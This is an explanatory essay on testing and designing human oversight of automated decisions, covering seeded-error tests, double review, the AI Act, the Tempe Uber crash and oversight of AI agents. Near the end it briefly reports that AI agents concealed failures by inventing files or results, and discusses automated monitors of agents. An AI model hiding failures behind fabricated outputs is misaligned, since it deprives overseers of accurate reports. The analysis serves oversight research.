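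A screener can score poorly because the software happened to choose difficult images. Reliability is the share of the variation in scores that comes from real differences between screeners rather than from such chance. Buser and colleagues estimated it from 1.2 million projected images and 728 screeners over four years. They split each screener's results in half and checked how well one half predicted the other.

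| Reliability | What it is good enough for | Images needed per screener, average (range) |
|---|---|---|
| 0.7 | Comparing groups | 125 (93 to 189) |
| 0.8 | Decisions about one person, at a minimum | 214 (159 to 324) |
| 0.9 | Decisions about one person, ideally | 481 (357 to 728) |

Screeners saw an average of 345 projected images in six months. That is enough for their scores to reach a reliability of 0.8 but not 0.9, so an airport that penalises screeners based on six months of scores will sometimes penalise people whose low scores were due to chance.

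The number of images needed roughly doubled over the four years, probably because screeners were catching more of them. When nearly all screeners catch over 90% of the images, their scores differ so little that chance explains more of the difference. Buser and colleagues recommend replacing the easiest images before that happens.

More images help in a predictable way. If a test becomes *k* times as long, then:

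new reliability = k × old reliability ÷ (1 + (k − 1) × old reliability)

If 100 images give a reliability of 0.7, 200 images give 1.4 ÷ 1.7, or about 0.82.

### How many seeded errors an office needs

The benefits office may care less about how Elena compares with her colleagues than about how many errors she catches. The number of seeded errors needed to measure that is approximately:

number = 1.96² × rate × (1 − rate) ÷ margin²

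The usual 95% confidence level corresponds to a z-score of 1.96. To measure a detection rate of 90% to within 5 percentage points at that level, the office needs 1.96² × 0.9 × 0.1 ÷ 0.05², or about 138 seeded errors.

| Detection rate | To within 10 points | To within 5 points |
|---|---|---|
| 90% | 35 | 138 |
| 80% | 61 | 246 |
| 60% | 92 | 369 |

Elena reviews 250 files a day. If 1% of them contain seeded errors, she'll have seen 138 of those files after about 11 weeks. The office could get a combined figure for all four reviewers in under three weeks, but that would hide a reviewer who is doing badly. It could also seed more errors, but seeding 3% of files would double the share of wrong files. People catch more errors when errors are common, so the result could look better than Elena's ordinary work.

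The 138 errors also have to resemble the system's real ones. If 130 are misread payslips and eight involve self-employed claimants, Elena could miss all eight and still score 94%.

If 3% of files contain errors, finding 138 real errors would take 383 hours of careful checking. Reviewing 138 seeded errors would take less than 12 hours, plus the time to prepare them. But only the search for real errors can uncover kinds that nobody thought to plant. The office could check a small random sample of files each month and model new seeded errors on the real ones it finds.

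### Planting errors in welfare and medicine

Seeding is unusually easy at an airport. The passenger loses a few seconds at most, and everyone agrees on what a gun is.

A benefits office should never test reviewers by changing the decision on a live claim. If a reviewer catches 80% of errors, one in five of the claimants whose decisions were changed would receive a wrong refusal that the office had written on purpose. The office should invent claimants or use closed cases with the names changed, and the software must withdraw each test file before any letter or payment goes out, whatever the reviewer decides. A careful reviewer may try to ring the employer named on an invented payslip. The office could have a colleague answer that number, or reveal the test at that point and count the call as a sign of proper checking.

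Hospitals can also plant test scans, as in the American mammogram study described earlier. A hospital that did this regularly would have to keep invented findings out of real patients' records and make sure they didn't trigger letters calling people back for tests. It would be wrong to put invented scans in an emergency queue, where each one could delay a real patient's treatment. Doctors there could review old cases in a separate session, although they'd probably be more alert than usual because they'd know it was a test.

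The office can plant a misread payslip to test reviewers, but planting errors doesn't work for decisions with no agreed answer, such as whether someone with back pain is fit for work when two competent assessors would disagree. Langer and colleagues make a similar point about fairness, which has several definitions that no system can satisfy at once. For such cases, the office could compare a reviewer's decisions with those of several experienced people who judged the same files separately, though this would measure agreement rather than accuracy.

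Seeding also takes time from real claimants. Ten invented files a day at five minutes each would use 50 of the team's 1,440 minutes, or about 3.5%. That seems a reasonable use of time to learn whether the rest of the team's reviewing does any good.

The office should also protect the reviewers. It should tell them that it plants errors, as airports do, and how it will use the results. George's manager already questions every decision George overturns, and could also use a list of his misses to put pressure on him. Until the office has enough results to score him reliably, it should use them for training and keep them out of his appraisal.

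### What a second reviewer adds

If testing shows that each reviewer misses 20% of wrong decisions, the office could have two people check every file and send a decision back if either objects. An error then gets through only if both miss it:

share both miss = m² + r × m × (1 − m)

Here *m* is each reviewer's miss rate and *r* is the correlation between their misses, from 0 if they are unrelated to 1 if both always miss the same errors.

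| Correlation | Share both miss | Errors that get through, out of 30 |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 4% | about 1 |
| 0.25 | 8% | 2 or 3 |
| 0.5 | 12% | 3 or 4 |
| 1 | 20% | 6 |

A correlation of 0.5 therefore halves the benefit of the second reviewer, who prevents 8 percentage points of misses instead of 16.

Two reviewers could both miss 12% of the system's errors for different reasons. The second reviewer might copy the first on half the files and check the other half properly. Or the two might work separately, but a third of the errors are so hard that each reviewer misses 60% of them, while both catch all the rest. Separating the reviewers fixes only the first problem. The second calls for someone with different knowledge or better information.

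The office can measure how much the two reviewers' misses overlap by giving both the same 138 seeded errors. The two should miss about 6 of the same errors if their misses are unrelated, and about 17 if the correlation is 0.5.

A second reviewer also adds false alarms. The next table assumes that each reviewer wrongly overturns 5% of correct decisions and that their errors are independent.

| Who can overturn a decision | System's errors let through | Right decisions overturned | Wrong decisions in total |
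|---|---|---|---|
| One reviewer alone | 6 | about 48 | about 54 |
| Either of two reviewers | 1 | about 95 | about 96 |
| Two reviewers, only if both agree | 11 | 2 | 13 |

The AI Act's two-person rule for biometric matches works like the middle row, because either person can block a match. That makes sense if a false match could lead to an arrest and blocking a match does little harm. The bottom row has by far the fewest wrong decisions, but it lets through almost twice as many of the system's own errors as a single reviewer, so it would be a poor choice for cancer screening.

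### Checking in sequence or in parallel

In parallel checking, both reviewers judge every file without seeing each other's answers. In sequential checking, the second reviewer starts after the first has finished and may see only some of the files.

Sequential checking reduces false alarms with little extra work. The first reviewer overturns about 72 decisions a day. If a second reviewer checks only those, and a decision changes only if both agree, the office gets the results in the bottom row of the table with six extra hours of work. Having the second reviewer check all 1,000 files in parallel would take 83 hours and produce the same results.

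It saves much less when the aim is to find errors the first reviewer missed. Her six missed errors are among the 928 decisions she approved, so the second reviewer has to read nearly everything anyway. The office might as well have the two work in parallel, so that neither can copy the other.

A sequential check also reveals the first reviewer's opinion to the second. Even if the office hides the first answer, a second reviewer who receives only overturned decisions knows that a colleague objected to each one. Mixing in some approved files would make the first answer harder to guess. The first reviewer may also take less care if she expects someone else to find her mistakes. The office could test this by planting errors with and without a second check.

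### Checklists and experiments for the AI Act

An authority that inspects a deployer under the AI Act needs a test it can repeat in many organisations. Langer and colleagues described two extremes in 2025.

An auditor can use a checklist to confirm that the reviewer has had training, knows about automation bias and has a stop button. This is quick, and companies already use similar methods for other product rules. But an organisation could tick every box without its reviewers catching any errors. The list could also keep growing, since someone could always add another required skill or a maximum session length.

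In an experiment, reviewers oversee a system for a set time while researchers record whether they detect its errors and correct them properly. Researchers could also compare two screen designs or two kinds of explanation to see which helps reviewers more. Experiments test the outcome the law is meant to produce, but they require people who know how to design and interpret them. The results may not apply to another workplace, and nobody has settled whether a deployer should repeat the experiment after every software update or change of staff.

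Langer and colleagues don't estimate how much work either method takes, so these are rough estimates for the benefits office. An auditor could probably complete a checklist in a day. Testing all four reviewers on 138 seeded errors each would take 46 hours in total at five minutes a file, or about two days of the team's reviewing time, plus preparation. A small company with one part-time reviewer would find it harder to spare the time and expertise.

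One way to combine the methods, they suggest, is to run an experiment when a checklist doesn't give a clear result. But a checklist can give a clear result that is wrong. Elena would pass because she has the training, the authority and a working stop button, even though she has only 86 seconds for a five-minute job. It would be safer to decide whether to run an experiment by how much harm a missed error could do, and to require at least some seeded errors wherever that harm is serious, even if the checklist result is good.

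Standards could eventually specify which test a deployer has to use. When Langer and colleagues wrote in April 2025, the European standards bodies CEN and CENELEC were developing a "Trustworthiness Framework" that would cover human oversight, and the international standard ISO/IEC 42105 was an early committee draft that could still change a lot. The European work matters more for the AI Act because a provider that follows a European standard is legally presumed to meet the requirements the standard covers, once the EU has formally listed it. An international standard doesn't have this effect unless Europe adopts it.

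Langer and colleagues warn that until there are concrete standards, a deployer could defend almost any arrangement afterwards as the best one possible. A standard that listed only training and stop buttons would make that defence easier. Inspectors could compare detection rates if the standard required deployers to measure and record them, even without setting a minimum.

### Reviewing as a job

A test can show that Elena catches fewer errors than she did six months ago, but not why. She may no longer see the point of the work. In their 2025 workshops on AI grading, Faas and colleagues used a model from organisational psychology to develop twelve considerations for designing reviewers' software. In that model, good work is stimulating, gives people a sense of mastery and some control, connects them with others and makes tolerable demands. Workshop participants liked looking for the AI's typical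 weaknesses and settling borderline grades.

*What UI Design Can Do For "Good" Oversight Work* (Faas, Dargasz and colleagues, 2026) reports a three-month study of eight university tutors. An AI learning assistant helped 159 students with statistics exercises, and each tutor had to review at least five of its conversations a week and comment on its behaviour. The researchers attended weekly meetings, held two workshops and gave out four questionnaires.

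The tutors found the workload manageable but the task repetitive, and one called it "like a chore". Most of all, they didn't know whether their comments changed anything. Their doubt was reasonable, because the lecturer wanted to check the comments' quality before using them, and the assistant's instructions changed only once, in week nine. Tutors mentioned the task less and less in their meetings as the term went on.

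In the same week, the researchers updated the software so that tutors could choose conversations by length, save some for later, share interesting ones with each other, message students and receive feedback on their own comments. Tutors liked choosing and sharing conversations, and all but one felt more competent than before. But they still doubted that their work made a difference, which the researchers attribute to how the task was set up rather than to the interface.

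The study had eight tutors and no comparison group, so it can't show how common these feelings are. It also didn't measure how many of the assistant's mistakes the tutors caught, so the link between a better job and better review remains a reasonable guess. Some of the features could also undermine each other. If Elena could choose the most interesting files, she might not read the dull ones, where misread payslips are usually found. The office could let her choose the order and still require her to review every file.

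Feedback on seeded errors would show Elena how well she is doing, but the claimants in those files don't exist, so catching the errors helps nobody directly. The office could also send her a monthly note about the real refusals she corrected and how much money the claimants received as a result.

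## Is it reasonable to rely on human review?

An office can test whether its reviewers miss too many errors, but most general laws let it use its system without doing so. Ben Green (2022) argues in *The flaws of policies requiring human oversight of government algorithms* that governments should stop treating human review as a remedy for harmful algorithms. He examined 41 laws, guidelines and other policy documents from around the world. Twenty restrict decisions that are "solely" automated, 14 stress that staff keep their discretion, and seven ask for "meaningful" human involvement.

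### Green's argument

The argument has three steps:

1. People can't reliably oversee algorithms.
2. The policies assume that they can, and rarely cite evidence for it.
3. The policies therefore make flawed algorithms look acceptable without fixing them, and let agencies and vendors shift the blame for any harm onto the staff who use them.

For the first step, Green cites research on automation bias and on how people use predictions. An algorithm's advice can make people's predictions more accurate, but people are usually wrong when they depart from it.

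A 2016 Wisconsin Supreme Court case illustrates the third step. The court considered whether judges could use COMPAS, a program that scores how likely a defendant is to be arrested again, in sentencing. It acknowledged that the program was imperfect but allowed it as long as judges used their discretion. In Green's view, that discretion protects a defendant only if the judge can recognise a wrong score.

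Green would keep human review, but he wants an agency to justify both the algorithm and its human oversight before using them. The agency would explain in writing why the algorithm suits the decision and show evidence that the proposed oversight works. It would then publish this justification and wait for democratic approval. If an algorithm violates fundamental rights or is untrustworthy, the agency shouldn't use it even with a reviewer. Robodebt should have failed at this point, however many staff checked its notices, because its method had no proper legal basis.

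The benefits office could gather the evidence from closed cases with known answers. Some caseworkers would decide these cases with the system's help and others without it, and the office would compare the two groups' mistakes.

The delay causes harm if the existing process makes more mistakes than the system would. Suppose caseworkers working alone get 60 of the day's 1,000 decisions wrong, and the system would get only 30 wrong. Waiting six months for approval, or about 125 working days, would mean about 3,750 extra wrong decisions. The agency that wants the system would also run the tests, so somebody independent would have to check them.

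### Can better conditions make review reliable?

Reviewers' performance depends on conditions that a deployer can change, which is the best reply to Green's first step. In *On the Quest for Effectiveness in Human Oversight*, Sterz and colleagues define an effective reviewer as someone who meets four conditions:

- Causal power: she can change what the system does, or its effects. A stop button that doesn't work gives her none.
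- Epistemic access: she knows enough about the situation to see the risk and what to do about it.
- Self-control: she can choose an action and carry it out, which she may be unable to do if she is severely short of sleep or the job is too dull for anyone to stay attentive.
- Fitting intentions: she wants to reduce the risk, and gives other people's interests suitable weight.

They list 16 factors that help or hinder these conditions, and a deployer controls many of them. For example, a company may tell an HR manager to invite only the best candidates and also to stop the hiring software from treating candidates unfairly. If the manager thinks that correcting an unfair ranking means inviting weaker candidates, the two duties conflict. The company could give the job of preventing unfairness to someone else.

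System design can also help. In one method, the system offers a short list of answers that contains the right one with a chosen probability, such as 95%. If the list has only one answer, the system decides alone. Otherwise, a person chooses from the list. Sterz and colleagues cite research in which this method produced more accurate decisions on some tasks than letting the person choose any answer.

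Green himself mentions a case in which human reviewers did well. Allegheny County in Pennsylvania uses software to score reports of child neglect and abuse, and a fault made it show some wrong scores. An evaluation in 2020 found that staff overrode many of these errors and followed the wrong scores less often than correct ones, even though an override could require a supervisor's approval. Staff had other information about the families, which a reviewer who sees only a score would lack.

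These examples show that "people can't do it" is too strong as a general claim, but not that any particular deployer has created the right conditions. Sterz and colleagues deliberately leave open how much knowledge or power is enough, because it varies with the task, so an office could call its reviewers effective after a two-hour course. Green's demand for evidence therefore still applies. Ford School's *Green describes practical problems with algorithm oversight* (2025) quotes him on people who review decisions to ban Gmail accounts and "are on a tight schedule". The employer could change the schedule, but would still need to measure whether the reviewers made better decisions as a result.

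### Is imperfect review better than none?

A law can require human review without assuming that reviewers catch everything. The European Commission described oversight as necessary alongside other safeguards when it proposed the AI Act, and the Act also has rules on accuracy, data and risk management. A reviewer who catches half of the errors that get past those safeguards might still be worth having.

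Whether the reviewer is worth having depends on what the office would do without her. The table is based on the earlier figures, in which she catches 80% of wrong decisions and overturns 5% of right ones, and on the assumption that caseworkers alone would make 60 mistakes.

| Who decides 1,000 cases | Wrong decisions with a good system | Wrong decisions with a poor system |
|---|---|---|
| Caseworkers, without the system | 60 | 60 |
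| The system alone | 30 | 300 |
| The system, with a reviewer | about 54 | about 95 |

With the poor system, the reviewer prevents about 205 wrong decisions a day, so imperfect review is far better than none. But claimants receive about 35 more wrong decisions a day than they did before the office had it. Green's worry about false security still applies if the promise of a reviewer persuaded the office to buy the system.

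Imperfect review can also replace other protections. If a weak reviewer is enough to take a decision outside Article 22 of the GDPR, the claimant may be worse off than with no reviewer, because she loses specific rights to challenge the decision and gains only a quick look at her file. The objection that imperfect review is better than none works best for laws like the AI Act, where adding a reviewer doesn't remove a system from the rules.

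### Review for reasons other than accuracy

Green's third step is partly a causal claim. He shows that officials and courts cite human discretion when they defend algorithms, but they might have approved the same algorithms without it. There is some evidence that human involvement reassures people. Laux's *Institutionalised distrust and human oversight of artificial intelligence* (2023) cites an experiment in which people initially trusted an AI system more when told that a human was in the loop. That trust is misplaced if the human can't oversee the system effectively.

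A more basic objection is that review may be justified even if it never corrects an error. Suppose the system rightly refuses a woman's claim because her savings, which she had put aside for her mother's funeral, are above the limit. A caseworker who listens to her can explain the rule, tell her whether an exception exists and help her appeal. This help would not change the error rate, because the decision was already correct.

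Dignity may require that somebody consider the person affected by a decision as someone with reasons of her own. Due process requires that she know about the decision and have a real chance to challenge it. Green accepts that individual justice needs human judgement when a decision involves ethics or context, although he also cites doubts about a general right to a human decision.

These reasons support only some kinds of review. Elena approves files in 86 seconds each and never meets a claimant, so she gives nobody a hearing. The claimant may not know she exists. A caseworker who can hear an appeal and change the result serves these values much better. But an appeal, like the UK's right to contest a decision, helps only people who ask for one, and Green warns that many lack the knowledge or means to do so. An office could reduce that problem by putting a named person's phone number on every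 refusal.

This also takes staff time. If a fifth of the 250 people refused each day wanted a 15-minute call, the calls would take 750 minutes, over half of the four reviewers' combined day. A claimant who is wrongly refused still can't pay her rent, however kind and careful the explanation, so treating people with dignity doesn't excuse an office from measuring its errors.

### Who takes the blame when review fails

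Madeleine Clare Elish's *Moral Crumple Zones* (2019) uses the term "moral crumple zone" for a person who takes the blame when an automated system fails, despite having had little control over it. Just as a car's crumple zone absorbs the force of a crash to protect the people inside, this person absorbs blame that could otherwise harm the system's reputation and the people who designed and managed it.

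One of Elish's examples is the 1979 accident at the Three Mile Island nuclear plant in Pennsylvania. A valve stuck open and cooling water drained away. The operators thought there was too much water and made the accident worse by switching off the emergency pumps. More than a third of the reactor's core melted. But the control room had no direct display of the water level in a key tank, and the indirect reading was wrong. Managers had also known for weeks about problems with the pipe whose blockage began the accident. News reports nevertheless concentrated on human error.

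Sterz and colleagues argue that a person is morally responsible for reducing a risk only if she has causal power, epistemic access and self-control. Elena lacks epistemic access to a misread payslip if the office gives her no time to open it. If the office then disciplines her for missing the error, it misplaces the blame for a failure that it caused. The EDPS likewise warns deployers not to use a human reviewer to deflect accountability for a system's decisions.

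### The Tempe crash

A death in Tempe, Arizona, is a harder case, because the reviewer had real control and didn't use it. On the night of 18 March 2018, an Uber test car was driving itself at 45 mph when Elaine Herzberg, aged 49, began to push her bicycle across the road ahead. An operator sat at the wheel to watch the road and take over if necessary. The US crash investigator's report, NTSB's *Collision Between Vehicle Controlled by Developmental Automated Driving System and Pedestrian* (2019), gives the sequence:

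- 5.6 seconds before impact, the system detected Herzberg. It classified her at different times as a vehicle, an unknown object and a cyclist, and never predicted her path correctly.
- 1.2 seconds before impact, it determined that a collision was imminent. Uber had designed it not to brake hard merely to soften a crash it couldn't avoid, and relied on the operator to act.
- About one second before impact, the operator looked up. She had been streaming a television show on her phone.
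- 0.02 seconds before impact, she began to steer. The car hit Herzberg at 39 mph and killed her.

The investigators found that an attentive operator would probably have had time to avoid the crash or reduce its force. They ruled out fatigue and named the operator's distraction as the probable cause. They also listed failures by Uber, the state of Arizona and Herzberg as contributing factors.

| Who | What they controlled | What they did |
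|---|---|---|
| The operator | Her eyes, the brake and the wheel | Looked away from the road for long periods |
| Uber | The car's design and the operator's working conditions | Removed the second operator, rarely checked the video of operators at work, and switched off Volvo's own collision warning and automatic braking |
| Arizona | Permission to test on public roads | Had no safety-focused approval process |

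Marc Green, in *Death By Uber 4*, objects to naming the operator as the cause and Uber as only a contributor. He argues that 72 routine trips around the test route made a loss of vigilance inevitable, and that the term "automation complacency" places the fault in the operator's mind. The NTSB points out that it doesn't assign blame, and a "probable cause" isn't a legal verdict, though readers can easily mistake it for one.

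Marc Green's argument applies better to an operator whose mind wanders than to one who watches a television show. The operator could have left her phone in her bag, so it is fair to hold her responsible for that choice, but not necessarily for the whole failure. If Uber had replaced her the day before, the new operator would have sat alone in the same car, with the same brakes disabled and the same camera that managers rarely checked. Uber could have expected that one of its operators would eventually look away, with or without a phone, and it had removed several safeguards that might have saved a pedestrian when that happened.

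Prosecutors decided in 2019 that they had no basis for criminal charges against Uber, which had reportedly settled with Herzberg's family, according to FreightWaves' *Uber’s “inadequate safety culture” contributed to fatal crash*. The operator, however, pleaded guilty to endangerment in 2023 and received three years' probation.

A fairer rule would hold the deployer responsible for any lapse an ordinary reviewer might have under the same conditions, and punish the reviewer only for conduct she could reasonably have avoided. Under this rule, both Uber and the operator would have had to answer for Herzberg's death. The rule would also give companies a reason to prepare for lapses. After the crash, Uber put a second operator back in its test cars and began to monitor operators' attention in real time, both of which it could have done earlier.

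### Rules that expect reviewers to fail

Laux proposes that rules for human oversight should assume that reviewers will sometimes lack skill or have bad incentives. He calls this "institutionalised distrust" and takes the idea from democratic theory. Elections and independent courts exist because officials may abuse their power, and these checks make it easier for citizens to trust their government. A jury similarly has twelve members partly because one juror might be corrupt.

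He applies six principles to AI oversight:

- Justification: a public body shows why it uses the system and that its reviewers are competent, ideally with test results.
- Periodical mandates: outside auditors rotate, so that they don't go easy on a client to win repeat work.
- Collective decisions: several people decide together.
- Limited powers: oversight bodies check one another, and none controls everything.
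- Accountability: people can complain, appeal or go to court.
- Transparency: the public can see how review works and how well reviewers do in tests.

The principles can conflict. An auditor who moves on every two years has less chance to learn a complicated system, so Laux suggests combining some rotation with a minimum standard of competence.

He argues that a group needs at least three members to gain much from combining their judgements, whereas the AI Act requires two people to check biometric matches. On the benefits office's figures, if three reviewers judged each file independently and the majority decided, they would let through about 3 of the day's 30 wrong decisions and overturn about 7 right ones. That would leave about 10 wrong decisions, compared with about 54 for one reviewer. But checking all 1,000 files at five minutes each would take about 42 reviewers instead of 14. The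 gain would also shrink if the three tended to make the same mistakes, or persuaded each other to make them.

Publishing test results costs much less. An office that had to publish its reviewers' detection rate would find it hard to call a 40% rate effective oversight. It might plant easier errors to raise the rate, so someone outside the office should choose the test files. The Parliament Magazine's *AI Act should mandate human oversight tests* used the Tempe crash to argue for compulsory testing while the Act was still a proposal. Laux found no such duty in the Commission's draft, but thinks technical standards should require deployers to disclose how their reviewers perform.

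Laux also raises the possibility of negligence claims against individual reviewers. Such claims could turn reviewers into moral crumple zones, unless courts first asked whether the deployer had given them a fair chance to do the job. His proposals are theoretical, and he expects several of them to have uncertain effects on reviewers' competence. Nobody has yet compared offices that adopted all six principles with offices that didn't.

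### Reviewing AI agents

An AI agent can ask for so many approvals that its user stops reading them. This could happen to a bookkeeper who uses an agent to pay 400 supplier invoices a month. Mitchell and colleagues discuss several remedies, which differ in how much they still require of the user.

Mitchell and colleagues mainly want developers and deployers to redesign agents and jobs around people's limits. Before Julia sees a large payment, the software could ask her to write down the amount she expects. It could also ask what assumption her approval depends on. Her employer could drop its target for invoices per hour and make sure the person who approves a payment doesn't benefit from it. They argue that better explanations from the agent won't be enough, because explanations can be wrong and users seldom study them.

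Mitchell and colleagues base their case for redesign on many studies of how attention and skill decline, but they didn't test whether their remedies reverse the decline. Some of their ideas are new, such as checking whether a reviewer asks for more information when the stakes rise. They acknowledge early evidence that users dislike systems designed to reduce over-reliance. In the heart-sound experiment described earlier, making people commit to an answer first didn't help overall.

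Another approach is to ask Julia about fewer, more important decisions. Her employer could let the agent pay invoices under £500 from known suppliers, which might leave her with 12 to approve. Supporters treat expert attention as scarce. Under this approach, she could spend half an hour on an unusual payment instead of a few seconds on each of 400. But supporters lack evidence from real workplaces that people who get fewer requests catch more of the serious problems. The rule also has to identify the important decisions. A dishonest supplier could split a false £6,000 bill into fifteen invoices of £400, and Julia would see none of them.

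A second program could also check the agent's work before it reaches her, for example by comparing the bank details on each invoice with those in the supplier's contract and sending her only the mismatches. This comparison needs no judgement, and the program wouldn't get bored. Automated reviewers at OpenAI and Anthropic stopped about 90% of dangerous actions in tests, as described earlier. But those companies develop the agents and tested their own checks on staged dangers, so the results don't show how many real dangerous actions would get through.

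An automated check may also fail when the agent does. If someone has forged the supplier's contract, both could accept the same false bank details. Mitchell and colleagues cite research in which agents concealed failures by inventing files or unsupported results. A checker that reads only the agent's summary would miss this, so it should compare the summary with the bank's records.

According to Mitchell and colleagues, people who expect better training to make human review of agents unnecessary are relying on advances nobody has demonstrated. They add that training on users' approval won't help if users approve without looking. An agent might still become reliable enough to work alone, but Julia's employer would need to know how often its agent fails, and the agent's own reports wouldn't be enough to establish that.

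The employer could combine all three approaches and also have Julia check some of the payments that no rule requires her to review. A random sample of 20 of the other 388 invoices would have about a 55% chance of including at least one of the fifteen false ones, and a sample of 40 about an 80% chance. At five minutes each, the larger sample would take her a little over three hours a month. She would also have to recognise the false invoice, which is more likely if she still pays some suppliers herself.
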